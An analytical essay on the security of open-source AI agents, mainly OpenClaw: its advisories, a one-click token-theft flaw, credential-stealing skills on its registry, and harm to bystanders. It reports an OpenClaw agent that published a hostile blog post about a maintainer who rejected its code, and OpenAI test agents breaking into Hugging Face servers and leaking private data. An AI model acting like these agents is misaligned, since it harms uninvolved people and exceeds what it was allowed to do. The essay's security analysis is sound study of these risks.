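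Testers find the most obvious bugs first. If random testing triggers a particular bug at a rate Eᵢ, the probability that nobody has found it after t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt), so rare bugs survive much longer than common ones. If the developers fix every bug as soon as testers find it, and there are enough bugs for random variation to average out, the failure rate of the whole program after long testing is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate.

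After 10,000 hours of testing, a program with K = 100 fails about once in every 100 hours of further testing, so an attacker who searches the same way will need about 100 hours to find a flaw.

Now suppose the code is closed, and that this makes every bug five times harder to find. The same 10,000 hours of testing then find only as many bugs as 2,000 hours would with open code. An attacker who had the code could find one of the remaining flaws in about 20 hours, but without it the search takes five times as long, which is 100 hours again.

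A company's own staff can read its closed code, which seems to give defenders an advantage. Anderson replied that a large product soon has tens of thousands of outside testers, who together do far more testing than the few dozen inside. His reply doesn't apply to an agent in a small private trial, where insiders may do most of the testing and attackers can't see the code.

The formula also implies that testers need roughly another 90,000 hours to get this program from one failure per 100 hours to one per 1,000, and that they will find about 230 bugs (100 × ln 10) in that time. Publishing the agent may attract enough people to complete those hours in weeks instead of years. But anyone who uses it during those weeks will be running a version with unfixed bugs, and an attacker may find any of the 230 first.

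### What tips the balance

Anderson argued that people should look for whatever breaks the symmetry between open and closed software, and he listed many candidates. He did not claim that the two are equally safe in practice.

The answer depends partly on who reviews the code. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, while an attacker can concentrate on a dull part of the program that nobody else has read. But Anderson noted that hostile testers find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor, and a famous open project attracts many researchers who want recognition for breaking it.

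Very rare bugs favour the attacker. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker, who needs only one bug, can expect to find one in about that time. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is roughly one in a thousand.

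The speed of repair also matters. In the ideal model, developers fix bugs at once, but a study Anderson cites found that IBM used to fix operating system bugs the eighth time someone reported them. Developers also keep adding code, which brings new bugs, and if they add it fast enough, the program never gets safer despite the fixes.

A fix protects only the people who install it. When Anderson wrote, most attacks over networks exploited flaws that already had patches. Many customers had good reason to delay installing them, since an update can break a working system.

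Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded from this that announcing and fixing a flaw may do net harm if the program has so many flaws that removing one hardly slows attackers down. He argued that anyone who hasn't installed the patch becomes trivially easy to attack. Arora, Telang and Xu argued instead for faster disclosure or greater vendor liability, because vendors otherwise put off repairs.

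Rescorla's objection is especially strong for open source because the fix is public, so an attacker can compare it with the code it replaced. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes how researchers built a test set from OpenClaw's published advisories by looking up each fix and taking the version of the code just before it. They recovered flawed code for 446 of the 602 advisories.

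### What reviewers found in OpenClaw

By its own published count, OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Submitters had marked 109 as critical, the highest severity, but the maintainers published only 14 of those and closed the other 95.

Steinberger called many of the false reports "wonderfully dumb". Some said that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do, or that someone who already has the owner's access token could use it to do harm. He wrote that handling an advisory used to mean dropping everything, which was annoying five times a year but unworkable fifteen times a day. The maintainers therefore wrote down what counts as a flaw, partly so they could cite it when closing bad reports.

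The maintainers have a conflict of interest because they are judging reports about their own software. "The agent runs commands" is useless as a bug report, but it describes a real danger to a beginner who doesn't expect it. So the 746 invalid reports show that most reporters found no broken safeguard, but not that most were describing something harmless.

If review was making OpenClaw safer, new flaws should have become harder to find. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories by date and type. Their counts fit well with the two later totals, 535 at the end of April and 602 in mid-May, and together the three sources give a rough rate of discovery:

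| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January – 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17–28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March – 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16–30 April | 65 | 4.3 |
| 1–15 May | 67 | 4.5 |

The rate fell sharply after February, which supports Steinberger's statement that hardening had reduced the number of incoming reports. But it then stayed at four or five a day. New flaws may have replaced the old ones, consistent with Anderson's point about new code, since the developers were shipping a release about every two days. Reviewers may also have lost interest or gained better tools, and the table doesn't show which of these causes affected the rate.

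OpenClaw's many users did not give it many reviewers. In mid-February, 15 of its 73 published security advisories were for flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its AI system, more than anyone else had found. The one critical flaw among them let an anonymous caller get past the list of approved phone numbers and reach the agent and its tools. Nine more were of high severity. Stanislav Fort, a co-founder of AISLE, wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running the software but "very few have actually been auditing it".

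Fort was advertising his company's product, but his list of who found each flaw supports his claim. AISLE and five other contributors earned 44 of the 75 credits for those advisories. These specialists reviewed OpenClaw because it was famous. An equally open but obscure agent with the same flaws could have no reviewers.

The specialists also kept finding the same kinds of mistake. Suwansathit and colleagues traced about a quarter of the advisories to the gateway and another quarter to the channels that connect chat apps. Each of 15 channels had its own code for deciding who may give orders, and many relied on a name the sender could change. Another 77 advisories concerned the approval system for commands, which was meant to predict what a command would do from its text.

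When flaws share a cause like this, fixing them one by one helps less than the number of fixes suggests. Defenders and attackers can both use a flaw in one channel to look for similar flaws in the other 14. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that attacks that combine weaknesses in several parts of the software will resist repairs made one part at a time. They also found that reviewers delivered the second wave of 150 advisories while the maintainers were still adding fixes for the first.

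Trail of Bits then examined OpenClaw more systematically. Its audit, which OpenClaw announced in September 2026, found 24 flaws, of which 2 were high in severity, 16 medium and 6 low, according to ClawBeat. Recurring problems included losing permissions when an agent passed a request along in several steps, and checking one thing but then acting on another. Revoking someone's access also did not always stop a task already running. The developers fixed every flaw that needed action, both in version 2026.8.1 and in a separate edition for users who want fewer changes.

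The audit of OpenClaw found no critical flaws, which is good news for a project that had published 14 critical advisories by April, but it is weaker evidence that releasing code openly makes an agent safer. Professionals did the audit and reported their findings in 27 private advisories, and a company can hire such people to read closed code. Openness did help OpenClaw get the audit, which took place under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. However, OpenAI also employs Steinberger and funds the foundation, so few hobby projects could count on the same help.

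Anderson wanted researchers to compare open and closed versions of the same program, which isn't possible for OpenClaw because it has no closed version. Steinberger can show that outsiders found and fixed hundreds of its flaws, but not that a closed project with the same resources would have taken longer to do so.

### One flaw, from discovery to unpatched users

CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let an attacker steal a user's token through a malicious link, shows where public review is fast and where it is slow.

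In late January 2026, an AI system run by the security company depthfirst found a weakness in OpenClaw's public code. A human researcher investigated it and combined it with a second weakness he had found himself. Together they let an attacker take over a victim's agent after a single click. OpenClaw's developers released a patch on 29 January, and depthfirst published the researcher's account, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), on 1 February.

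So far this is close to the ideal. An outsider read the code, reported the flaw to the developers and waited for the fix before making it public. The developers now aim to fix critical flaws within seven days, and they seem to have fixed this one at least that quickly.

But the fix was incomplete, and Depthfirst and another company, Snyk, soon found a way around the sandbox. The developers released another patch the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026). On 4 February, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) still listed the 29 January version "or later" as the one to install, so anyone who installed only the minimum version missed the second patch. The university also sensibly told users to replace their passwords and tokens if they had visited untrusted sites, since an update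 doesn't protect credentials that have already been stolen.

At that point the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted the day before that demonstration code existed and that a successful attack gave total control. The same record links to a write-up by another company, Ethiack. If Ethiack found the flaw independently, the flaw was not one of Anderson's billion-hour bugs, and an attacker could have found it too. That would weaken Rescorla's objection in this case, because fixing a flaw that several people can find deprives attackers of one they might have used.

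Users were much slower to install patches than the developers were to release them. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a SecurityScorecard scan in which 12,812 of 28,663 exposed addresses were open to a complete takeover. Many were running old versions even though patches existed. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported that attack code for three serious flaws, including this one, was public by then. Later that month, SecurityWeek wrote that a "huge number" of older versions were still in use and that attackers were still exploiting them.

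The delay was probably much longer for some users. In August, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that uses OpenClaw as a case study, still cited more than 15,000 copies that attackers could take over through known flaws. The scans behind that count miss private installations, which the malicious link could also reach.

Some of these users may have had reasons to delay updating. OpenClaw's list of its own posts includes "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", about two releases in April, and an interview on why updates were hard to get right. People who have had an update break their assistant will hesitate to install the next one. The slower-moving edition may help, since it gives them fixes with fewer new features.

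### AI on both sides

Both depthfirst and AISLE used AI to find the flaws. In Anderson's model, a tool that makes bugs ten times easier for everybody to find changes nothing in the long run, because it speeds up both testers and attackers. But an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while defenders have to confirm it, write, test and release a fix, and persuade people to install it.

When Raymond published his law, Torvalds said that finding a problem, rather than understanding and fixing it, was "the bigger challenge". Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that finding bugs "is now the easy part". In less than a day, one AI model built the firm a testing laboratory that would have taken a specialist two or three weeks. The hard work now is confirming each bug, judging its severity and writing a patch that the maintainers will accept.

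By late October 2026, the programme's running totals listed 2,036 potential bugs that Trail of Bits had reported in 70 programs. The maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 (23%), and another 213 fixes were waiting. The remaining 1,357 had no fix listed, although some reports had been closed on inspection. Trail of Bits also writes many of the patches itself, so projects without that help may be further behind on fixes.

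Some maintainers fix reported problems quickly. When Trail of Bits privately reported eight problems in aiohttp, a widely used networking library, its maintainers fixed all of them within hours.

For a while, incorrect reports were the larger problem. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, ended their reward scheme for security reports in January 2026, after fewer than 5% of the reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share had recovered to about 16% by April, and that in October curl's maintainer described the challenge as "high volume, high quality".

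Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports of all kinds, not just security reports, from 101 open-source projects. AI was involved in 0.7% of them in 2024 and in 8.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share they confirmed rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. These figures leave out reports where people used AI without leaving any sign of it.

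The study also found that reports were more likely to be right when people had used AI to reproduce or diagnose the bug, but not when they had used it to write the report. Maintainers still rejected about 24% of AI-generated demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5% of other demonstrations. The researchers then submitted 53 bugs they had found with AI and carefully checked, and maintainers had accepted 37 by the time the paper appeared.

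These results support OpenClaw's rule of giving low priority to any report that lacks steps to reproduce the problem or advice on how to fix it. The rule filters out low-quality automated reports and saves the maintainers work, but a user who has found a real flaw and doesn't know how to fix it may wait longer for someone to read the report.

Even correct reports are a burden when many people send the same one. Linus Torvalds complained in 2026 that duplicate AI-generated reports had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to an article cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). But duplicates can also help maintainers decide which flaws to fix first, because if ten people with ordinary tools find the same flaw, an attacker probably can too.

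AI also weakens the argument that a developer must publish an agent to get it reviewed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company found three exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine within days of their introduction. OpenClaw's maintainers now run an OpenAI tool and other scanners on proposed changes before accepting them. A developer can do much of this checking without publishing the code. However, OpenAI warns that its models produce many false alarms, and it had Trail of Bits check every finding by hand.

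AI review tools were weaker in November 2025, and Steinberger was working alone on a hobby project. He may not have had access to the kind of system that AISLE and depthfirst used two months later. A developer who releases an agent today has less excuse for leaving easily found flaws for the public to discover. But developers still need real use, as well as AI review, to learn what people will do with an agent, such as sending it a voice message it was never built to handle.

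Removing code is sometimes the better repair. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a project in which Anthropic used its model on 25 open-source programs, and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." The attack surface is everything in a program that an attacker can reach. OpenClaw's developers have moved functions from the core into optional plugins, so a user who doesn't install a plugin isn't exposed to its bugs.

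### Why advisory counts do not measure safety

Critics cite OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories as evidence of flaws, while Steinberger cites them as evidence that flaws are being fixed. The count supports either reading because it rises with both the number of flaws and the number of people looking for them. An agent with no advisories may be very safe, or nobody may have examined it.

Counts of OpenClaw's security advisories differ. *ASTELD* cites public trackers that had recorded just over 100 within five months of the project's breakthrough, while the project itself published several hundred in the same period. Some entries in a catalogue kept by the security company Corgea are labelled as duplicates of others.

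A larger problem is that some of the worst dangers never become advisories. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, only 11 (2.3%) concerned the text the model reads, where prompt injection happens. Prompt injection may well be the most serious threat to an ordinary user, but OpenClaw's maintainers don't treat it as a flaw unless it gets past a documented safeguard. The count also excludes risky design choices, such as leaving the sandbox off by default and the decision in version 2.0 to store passwords and keys unencrypted.

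In Anderson's terms, the important measure is how long a capable attacker would need to find the next serious flaw. Finding twenty-four flaws in a week would be much more worrying than finding them in a year. Auditors could make their results far more useful by reporting how many hours they spent and repeating the search to see whether the next flaw takes longer to find. Users would also benefit from knowing what share of running copies have the latest fixes, since a flaw that the developers have fixed can still cause harm in copies that haven't been updated.

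### Skills

Anderson models bugs as accidents that testing gradually eliminates. Malicious skills don't fit this model because they are deliberate, and an attacker can upload another after the maintainers remove one.

Skills run with the agent's permissions, but in January 2026 ClawHub published them without requiring approval. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone who had a text file and an account more than a week old could publish one. Popularity could also be misleading, since the skill that Cisco's researchers caught sending data to a stranger's server had reached first place through inflated numbers.

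The security company Koi began auditing ClawHub late that month and uncovered a campaign it called ClawHavoc. Attackers had uploaded professional-looking skills with instructions to install a helper program first. The helper stole passwords and keys, including the ones that control OpenClaw. Some skills had names very close to those of popular ones, and the attackers had inflated their download counts and ratings.

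Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined, about 12%, and later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. By 5 February, another team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The teams looked at different times and may have used different criteria. By any of these counts, a user who picked skills carelessly had a substantial chance of installing a malicious one.

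Anyone could read the text of these skills, just as they could read OpenClaw's own code. But most people install a skill to save work, and reading every line would take away that benefit. Public review worked once Koi started looking, but by then the skills had been available for some time.

OpenClaw's developers responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against about 70 antivirus programs and similar sources. They later added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and excessive powers, and then Tencent's scanner, AIG. An automated system called ClawScan combines the evidence and uses a language model to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

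In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three of the scanners on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May, before Tencent's scanner was added. The third scanner searches for dangerous patterns in code and text. The three rarely flagged the same skills. Of the skills flagged at all, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

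Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged about three-quarters of the skills ClawScan labelled suspicious. A registry that blocked only the skills all three scanners flagged would therefore stop at most 14 of the 206 labelled malicious.

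Blocking everything that looks doubtful would be no better. ClawScan labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38% of the registry. People will learn to ignore a warning that appears so often, and many of those skills are legitimate tools that need broad access. OpenClaw says it closed about 460 appeals in one month from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked.

These figures don't give true error rates because the labels were assigned by a language model that had read the scanners' results, not by human experts. A skill that fooled the whole system therefore counts as clean. Koc and colleagues plan to add labels from human reviewers. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which run or supply the scanners, but they say that no single scanner is enough.

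Some malicious skills still get past the scanners. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June, months after scanning began, researchers found several on ClawHub, including two that stole data from Macs. One weakness is that ClawScan reads a skill without running it, as ClawHub's sample report *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026) shows, so it may miss a skill that looks harmless but behaves differently once an agent follows it. An attacker can also keep changing and re-uploading a skill until the scanners stop flagging it.

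The maintainers have more control over skills than over the software. They can't recall a copy of OpenClaw, but they can refuse to list a skill, or remove one before more people install it. They could have used that control from the start. Publishing OpenClaw as open source didn't require them to run a registry where strangers could post instructions for other people's agents without any check.

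## Who is harmed besides the person who accepted the risk?

Someone who installs an unfinished agent after reading a clear warning has agreed to risk her own files, money and privacy. She can't agree on behalf of the people who write to her, the strangers her agent contacts or the company that owns her laptop. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) asks whether the people an agent affects have "meaningful awareness and consent". Most of them have neither, since they never saw the warning and may not know the agent exists.

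### A worked example

Suppose an agent saves a freelance translator $600 worth of time a year, and she pays $200 a year for the model. (These figures are invented.) Each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker takes over the agent. If that happens, she loses $5,000, and the attacker uses her email account to cheat her clients out of $25,000 in total. A stricter setup would cut the chance to 0.5% but take $100 worth of her time a year.

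| Per year (invented figures) | Standard setup | Stricter setup |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | +$600 | +$600 |
| Model fees | −$200 | −$200 |
| Work on the setup | $0 | −$100 |
| Her expected loss | −$100 | −$25 |
| **Result for her** | **+$300** | **+$275** |
| Her clients' expected loss | −$500 | −$125 |
| **Result for everyone** | **−$200** | **+$150** |

With the standard setup, the agent is worth $300 a year to her but costs her clients $500, so together they would be better off if she didn't run it. The stricter setup would make the agent worthwhile for the whole group. She has no selfish reason to choose it, though, because it costs her $100 and reduces her own expected loss by only $75.

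The user may also understand the risk perfectly. With the standard setup, she would gain from the agent until the chance of a takeover reached 8% a year, while the group as a whole would start to lose at about 1.3%. A better warning about her own losses wouldn't bring those two thresholds together.

Defenders of early release can fairly reply that nobody asks for consent to every small risk they impose. People drive past strangers and keep their friends' addresses on badly protected phones, and an absolute requirement for consent would rule out much of ordinary life. But drivers have to follow rules about brakes and speed that protect other people, and the strict setup in the example does a similar job. When others bear part of the risk, a developer who wants to justify a release needs evidence that their share is small, and the user's consent is not evidence of that.

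### People an agent contacts or imitates

An agent can affect other people even when no one attacks it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes how an agent with all of its owner's access may misread a vague request and send information to the wrong recipients.

In February 2026, OpenClaw agents began looking for partners for their owners on MoltMatch, a dating site that programmers built after Moltbook, the social network for agents, became famous. Nectar AI then made its own version. For an investigation published in Taipei Times (2026), reporters from the news agency AFP spoke to two people who had profiles they had not asked for.

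Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student, told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to see what it could do. The agent made him a MoltMatch profile and started screening potential dates. Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am". He had at least installed the software and given it a very broad instruction, whereas anyone who matched with him had done neither and was dealing with a profile he hadn't written or approved.

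June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. But her photos appeared on the profile of "June Wu", the third most wanted on Nectar AI's site, with nine matches. She called the discovery "really shocking" and wanted the profile removed. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her photos.

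If Chun is right, a human stole Chong's photos before any agent was involved. People stole photos long before OpenClaw, so her case is weak evidence that the software creates a new kind of harm. Luo's case is better evidence because his agent did something in his name that he hadn't thought of.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change that might make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and he had written up this task for beginners to learn from.

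The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun. It replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had published, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Willison examined the exchange and agreed that the agent was running on OpenClaw.

The agent's post convinced some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post rather than to his account of events. This is his impression of comments about himself, though he was in a good position to notice them. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

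The agent's owner came forward anonymously about six days after the post. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the owner described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. When it reported that somebody had commented on its work, the owner said they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner also said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh or read the post before it went up. After the complaints, they told it, "you should act more professional."

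Nobody outside can confirm this, and the owner had an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI. His main evidence, found with a reader's help, is that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that stretch. But the owner could have sent the agent instructions at any time.

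Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the owner ordered the attack, since both possibilities are bad for future targets. But it does matter for judging OpenClaw's developers, because their default text may have contributed if nobody ordered the attack, whereas an owner who ordered it would have misused the tool.

OpenClaw keeps a description of each agent's personality in a file, SOUL.md. The default version contains instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learns. MJ Rathbun's version was somewhat more combative. It included lines such as "Don't stand down", and the owner didn't know when that line had appeared. But the file contained no order to hurt anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training.

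The owner had followed some of the standard security advice by running the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the owner's personal data. This didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still post anything on the internet. Requiring the owner's approval before the agent published anything might have helped him, but only if the owner had read what they were approving.

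The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This made account suspension a weaker check on the agent.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent at once, had already removed his personal information from data brokers' lists, and had hours free that day to write a reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. His case shows that a stranger can become a target by doing routine volunteer work, though we can't predict from one case how many others will.

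### Employers and their customers

An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work computer accepts the risk for her employer as well as herself, because a prompt injection could then expose company files.

Employers can do more to protect themselves than Chong or Shambaugh could, because they can forbid the software or block it. But an employer first has to find out that the software is installed, and customers whose records are on the machine have no say. Employers rarely make such incidents public, so their losses from them are hard to judge.

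### Criminals and open security-testing agents

Other people download an agent to attack someone. Some security professionals have published agents that automate penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These agents work just as well on systems whose owners haven't given permission.

HexStrike AI is an open-source program that connects a language model to about 150 security tools. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that within hours of its release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly revealed flaws. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* identifies these as flaws in Citrix's networking equipment. The evidence was screenshots of forum posts by "alleged"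 attackers, who had good reason to boast about how much time the tool had saved them, so it showed little more than that criminals were interested.

Better evidence came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a group with suspected links to China that had used two open agents, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents explored the targets and checked for flaws with little human supervision. Google also saw attackers experimenting with OpenClaw itself in practice environments, apparently to make their attack code more reliable. A general-purpose assistant can therefore be useful to attackers even though it wasn't built for them.

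The clearest link between an open-source agent and actual damage involves CyberStrikeAI, which a developer in China put on GitHub in November 2025. Amazon's security staff had identified a server behind an AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which protect company networks. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* shows that the server was running CyberStrikeAI and communicating with its targets. The attackers broke into hundreds of firewalls, according to SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*.

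The Hacker News (2026) described the attacker as a suspected Russian speaker, so the tool seems to have reached someone far outside its developer's circle within about three months. It is less certain how much the tool contributed to the attack, because a program's presence on a server doesn't show how much it was used. Team Cymru found 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI in January and February 2026, and some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

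More serious cases followed. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) cite an open-source harness that someone used to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. They also argue that human approval, the usual safeguard for agents, lets a well-meaning user prevent an accident but does nothing to stop an attacker, who will approve the attack.

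### The older dispute over attack tools

Security professionals were arguing about whether to publish attack tools long before language models could use them. In 2019 Andrew Thompson wrote that releasing such tools on the internet without restriction had "no viable justification", a phrase that *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) quotes to dispute it. Thompson accepted that the tools serve security, according to the excerpts in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, but he objected to giving them to everyone. His opponents answered that testers use realistic attacks to persuade an organisation to take a danger seriously.

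Neither side had much data until Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, looked for published tools inside real malware. He compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries, extracted patterns from the resulting code, and searched a large malware database for them. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports.

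He found that attackers at every level of skill reused public tools. The least able copied code they didn't understand, while ordinary criminals adapted it to their own tools. Some of the most sophisticated groups also used public tools to hide who they were. The espionage group Turla used the well-known testing tool Metasploit for its first step into a network so that, if the attempt failed, the defenders would find only software that anybody could have used.

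Publication helped defenders too. Because the code was public, Litvak could write detection rules for it, and his company found tools belonging to the North Korean group Lazarus that had gone almost unnoticed. But he told The Daily Swig that he knew of no hard data on the benefits of publishing and had doubts about the most complete tools, which give an intruder nearly everything needed for an attack. His map of which groups reuse which tools can't show how many attacks would have failed or never happened if the tools had stayed private.

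Elastic (2024) found that security-testing tools produced about 54% of the malware alerts it observed, and that one of them, Cobalt Strike, accounted for 27%. Some of those alerts may come from authorised tests, which detectors can't distinguish from attacks. Cobalt Strike is a closed-source commercial product, but criminals have used pirated copies for years, so keeping a tool's source code private and charging for it evidently doesn't keep it away from attackers.

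Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack-simulation team, writes in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that using a published attack technique once took skill. A beginner had to build a test environment and work through failures, which gave defenders time to prepare. An AI model now does much of that work. Fussell used to think that sharing usually did more good than harm, but he now expects professionals to pause before they publish.

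Some researchers still release hacking agents openly. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which accompanies one such agent, argues that human testers are expensive, that many defenders lack access to closed agents, and that the release adds minimal risk because similar tools are already available and easy to make. The access argument is strong for a school or small charity that could never afford a professional test. The risk argument was more convincing for HexStrike's imitators than for whoever released the first capable tool.

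### Are users and attackers responsible instead?

A developer can reply that whoever misuses an agent is to blame for the result, and for deliberate attacks this is largely right. The people who broke into the firewalls chose their targets, and the person who stole Chong's photos would be in the wrong whatever software they used. MJ Rathbun's owner also made several choices that the default settings didn't require, including leaving the agent running for days after it had attacked someone.

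But blaming the attacker doesn't settle what the developer should have done. Two people can both be at fault for one injury, and a developer who could easily have prevented it should explain why they didn't, even if someone else acted worse. Blaming an attacker is an even weaker reply when the harm is accidental. When an attacker takes over a careful beginner's agent and uses it to cheat her friends, the beginner is a victim too. Happe and colleagues argue that responsibility for autonomous agents is spread across users, toolmakers and model companies, which makes it hard to say who should have stepped in.

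The reply also works only if someone can find the responsible person, and MJ Rathbun's owner is still anonymous. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to accountable owners, which is a question for the law as well as for developers. Until such rules exist, a victim who is told to pursue the user may have no remedy.

### Do closed agents do the same harm?

Closed agents have harmed outsiders on a much larger scale than MJ Rathbun did. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, broke into servers at Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had not agreed to be involved. The agents were looking for solutions to the test and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

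The case shows that open-source hobby projects are not the only source of harm to third parties. Critics of OpenClaw who ignore this case or Cobalt Strike are applying a double standard. But the case doesn't excuse an open release, because one developer's failure doesn't make it acceptable for another to expose people to harm.

An open-source agent can also be harder to stop after it has done harm. OpenClaw's developers could not switch off MJ Rathbun. Its owner could, but for six days nobody else knew who the owner was. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face are known to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI could switch them off.

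### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders use the same tools as attackers but may not benefit equally. Heldt and colleagues tested this by asking AI agents both to exploit and to repair the same flaws. They used five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions, so a model couldn't recall the answer. Across seven combinations of model and harness, the agents scored higher at repair in two environments and higher at attack in three. The widest gap favoured attackers, with average scores of 0.60 out of 1 for attack and 0.08 for repair.

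They also gave three systems 209 known memory flaws. One system, built on GPT-5.5, exploited 201 and repaired 178. An older OpenAI model exploited 161 and repaired 175, though the difference could be due to chance. On tasks involving cryptography, repair was clearly more successful than attack.

Repairs also didn't always prevent other attacks. In a separate experiment, a different attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%) in which a defending agent had stopped the original attack. Some of these intervals captured unfinished work, so the figure isn't a failure rate for final repairs.

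These results don't support a confident claim either way. The researchers chose software they knew well, and a repair has to meet different standards from an attack, such as keeping the program working. The reply about defenders is strongest for an organisation with staff who can run the agent, check its repairs and install them. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, but think cheaper testing could eventually help people who can't afford it today.

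The reply hardly applies to Chong and Shambaugh, who had no flawed software to repair. Shambaugh spent hours writing a blog post to defend himself, and Chong could only ask for the profile to be taken down. Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, written in 2019 by researchers at the security company Endgame, defends publishing attack tools alongside the matching defences. But it makes an exception for models that produce convincing fake text and images, because no developer can issue a patch that stops people from being deceived.

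## Would holding back have prevented harm or only postponed it?

Some of the harm that people blame on OpenClaw would have happened even if Steinberger had never published it. Thieves stole photos before it existed, and criminals had other agents to choose from. To judge the release fairly, we should count only the harm it added, which is its marginal risk.

### What OpenClaw added

Many of OpenClaw's abilities weren't new in November 2025. Krebs on Security pointed out that Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could also manage an inbox, run programs and browse the web. OpenClaw differed mainly in using information about its owner's life to act without waiting for a command.

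Omar Shahine, the Microsoft vice president in charge of its work with OpenClaw, described much the same gap to GeekWire in spring 2026. He said Microsoft's newest assistants still couldn't order food for someone stuck in meetings or move a call that clashed with a family dinner.

The added risk was greatest for people who had never used a coding agent, since they now had software that could delete their files. OpenClaw also came with permissive defaults and a registry where almost anyone could publish skills. A personal assistant doesn't need either, so a rival might have built one without them.

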